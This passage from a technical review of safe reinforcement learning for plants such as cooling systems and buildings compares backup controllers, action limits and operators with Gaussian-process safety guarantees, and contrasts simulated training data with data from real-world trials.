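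The linear model also doesn't match the simulated plant. The flow through a valve is proportional to its opening multiplied by the square root of the water level, so the valve's effect changes with the level. If the model is correct at a level of 66%, then at 45% the valve is 17% weaker than predicted, and at 87% it is 15% stronger. This error depends on the action, as in RL-CBF's pendulum, so a function $g(x)$ cannot represent it. Tonini and colleagues leave tests on real hardware to future work.

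### What industry uses in place of a GP guarantee

Some starting measures can keep a plant safe without a GP. Others only provide knowledge that a GP method would need.

| Starting measure | Can it replace a GP guarantee? | What it can supply to a GP method |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | Yes, if it takes over while it can still recover | A backup controller |
| Narrow action limits | Yes, if every permitted combination of actions is safe | A limit on how fast the plant can move |
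| Operators | Only on slow plants that they monitor closely | Safety limits and checks on the model |
| Simulator | No | A nominal model and a trained policy |
| Historical data | No | Measurements and kernel settings, mostly for normal operation |

Cooling suits the first three measures because temperatures usually change slowly. Suppose a room is 3°C below its limit and can warm by at most 0.1°C per minute under the worst permitted settings. It would take at least 30 minutes to reach the limit, enough time for six decisions at five-minute intervals. An operator or an automatic switch could return control to the old controller without using a GP, as long as that controller can stop the warming in the time left. Engineers must still know the maximum rate of warming. With a quadrotor, a person would have no time to react.

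An old controller may outperform a new one that relies on a poor model. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2014 result in which rule-based control outperformed model predictive control once model uncertainty exceeded about 67%. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) notes that the danger in data-centre cooling is especially high during early exploration and proposes using the existing rules as a prior policy.

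Simulators and historical data are less reliable substitutes, because neither shows how the real plant behaves in states it has never visited. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines imitation of recorded control with a thermal model that corrects unsafe actions. The model is built from records of safe operation but must also predict unsafe temperatures, so it has to rely on physical equations where it has no data. A GP without such equations returns to its prior there.

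### The gap between simulation and field evidence

Learners in simulation can collect far more data than a real plant provides. In the cruise-control simulation, the controller could take up to 600,000 measurements in the first six seconds. A building that records one measurement every five minutes would need 5.7 years to collect as many. Ceusters and colleagues trained each policy for 15 simulated years, compared with 12 days per house in the hardware trial.

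Ruddick and colleagues found that almost all earlier RL trials in real buildings had trained their agents offline, usually in detailed simulators. One such agent ran an office heating system for three months without exploratory actions and reduced heating demand by 16.6–18.2%. The few agents that learned directly on a building had simple rules that overrode bad actions. Like most of the building agents, the policies used in the real Crazyflie flights had already trained in simulation.

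None of the real trials described here used a GP, so none tested whether a GP's uncertainty band is reliable at the start. A trial that tested this would have to record, from the first step, how often new measurements fell inside the band and how often the filter or an operator intervened. If interventions weren't recorded, a plant that stayed safe because its old controller kept taking over would look the same as one with a well-calibrated GP.
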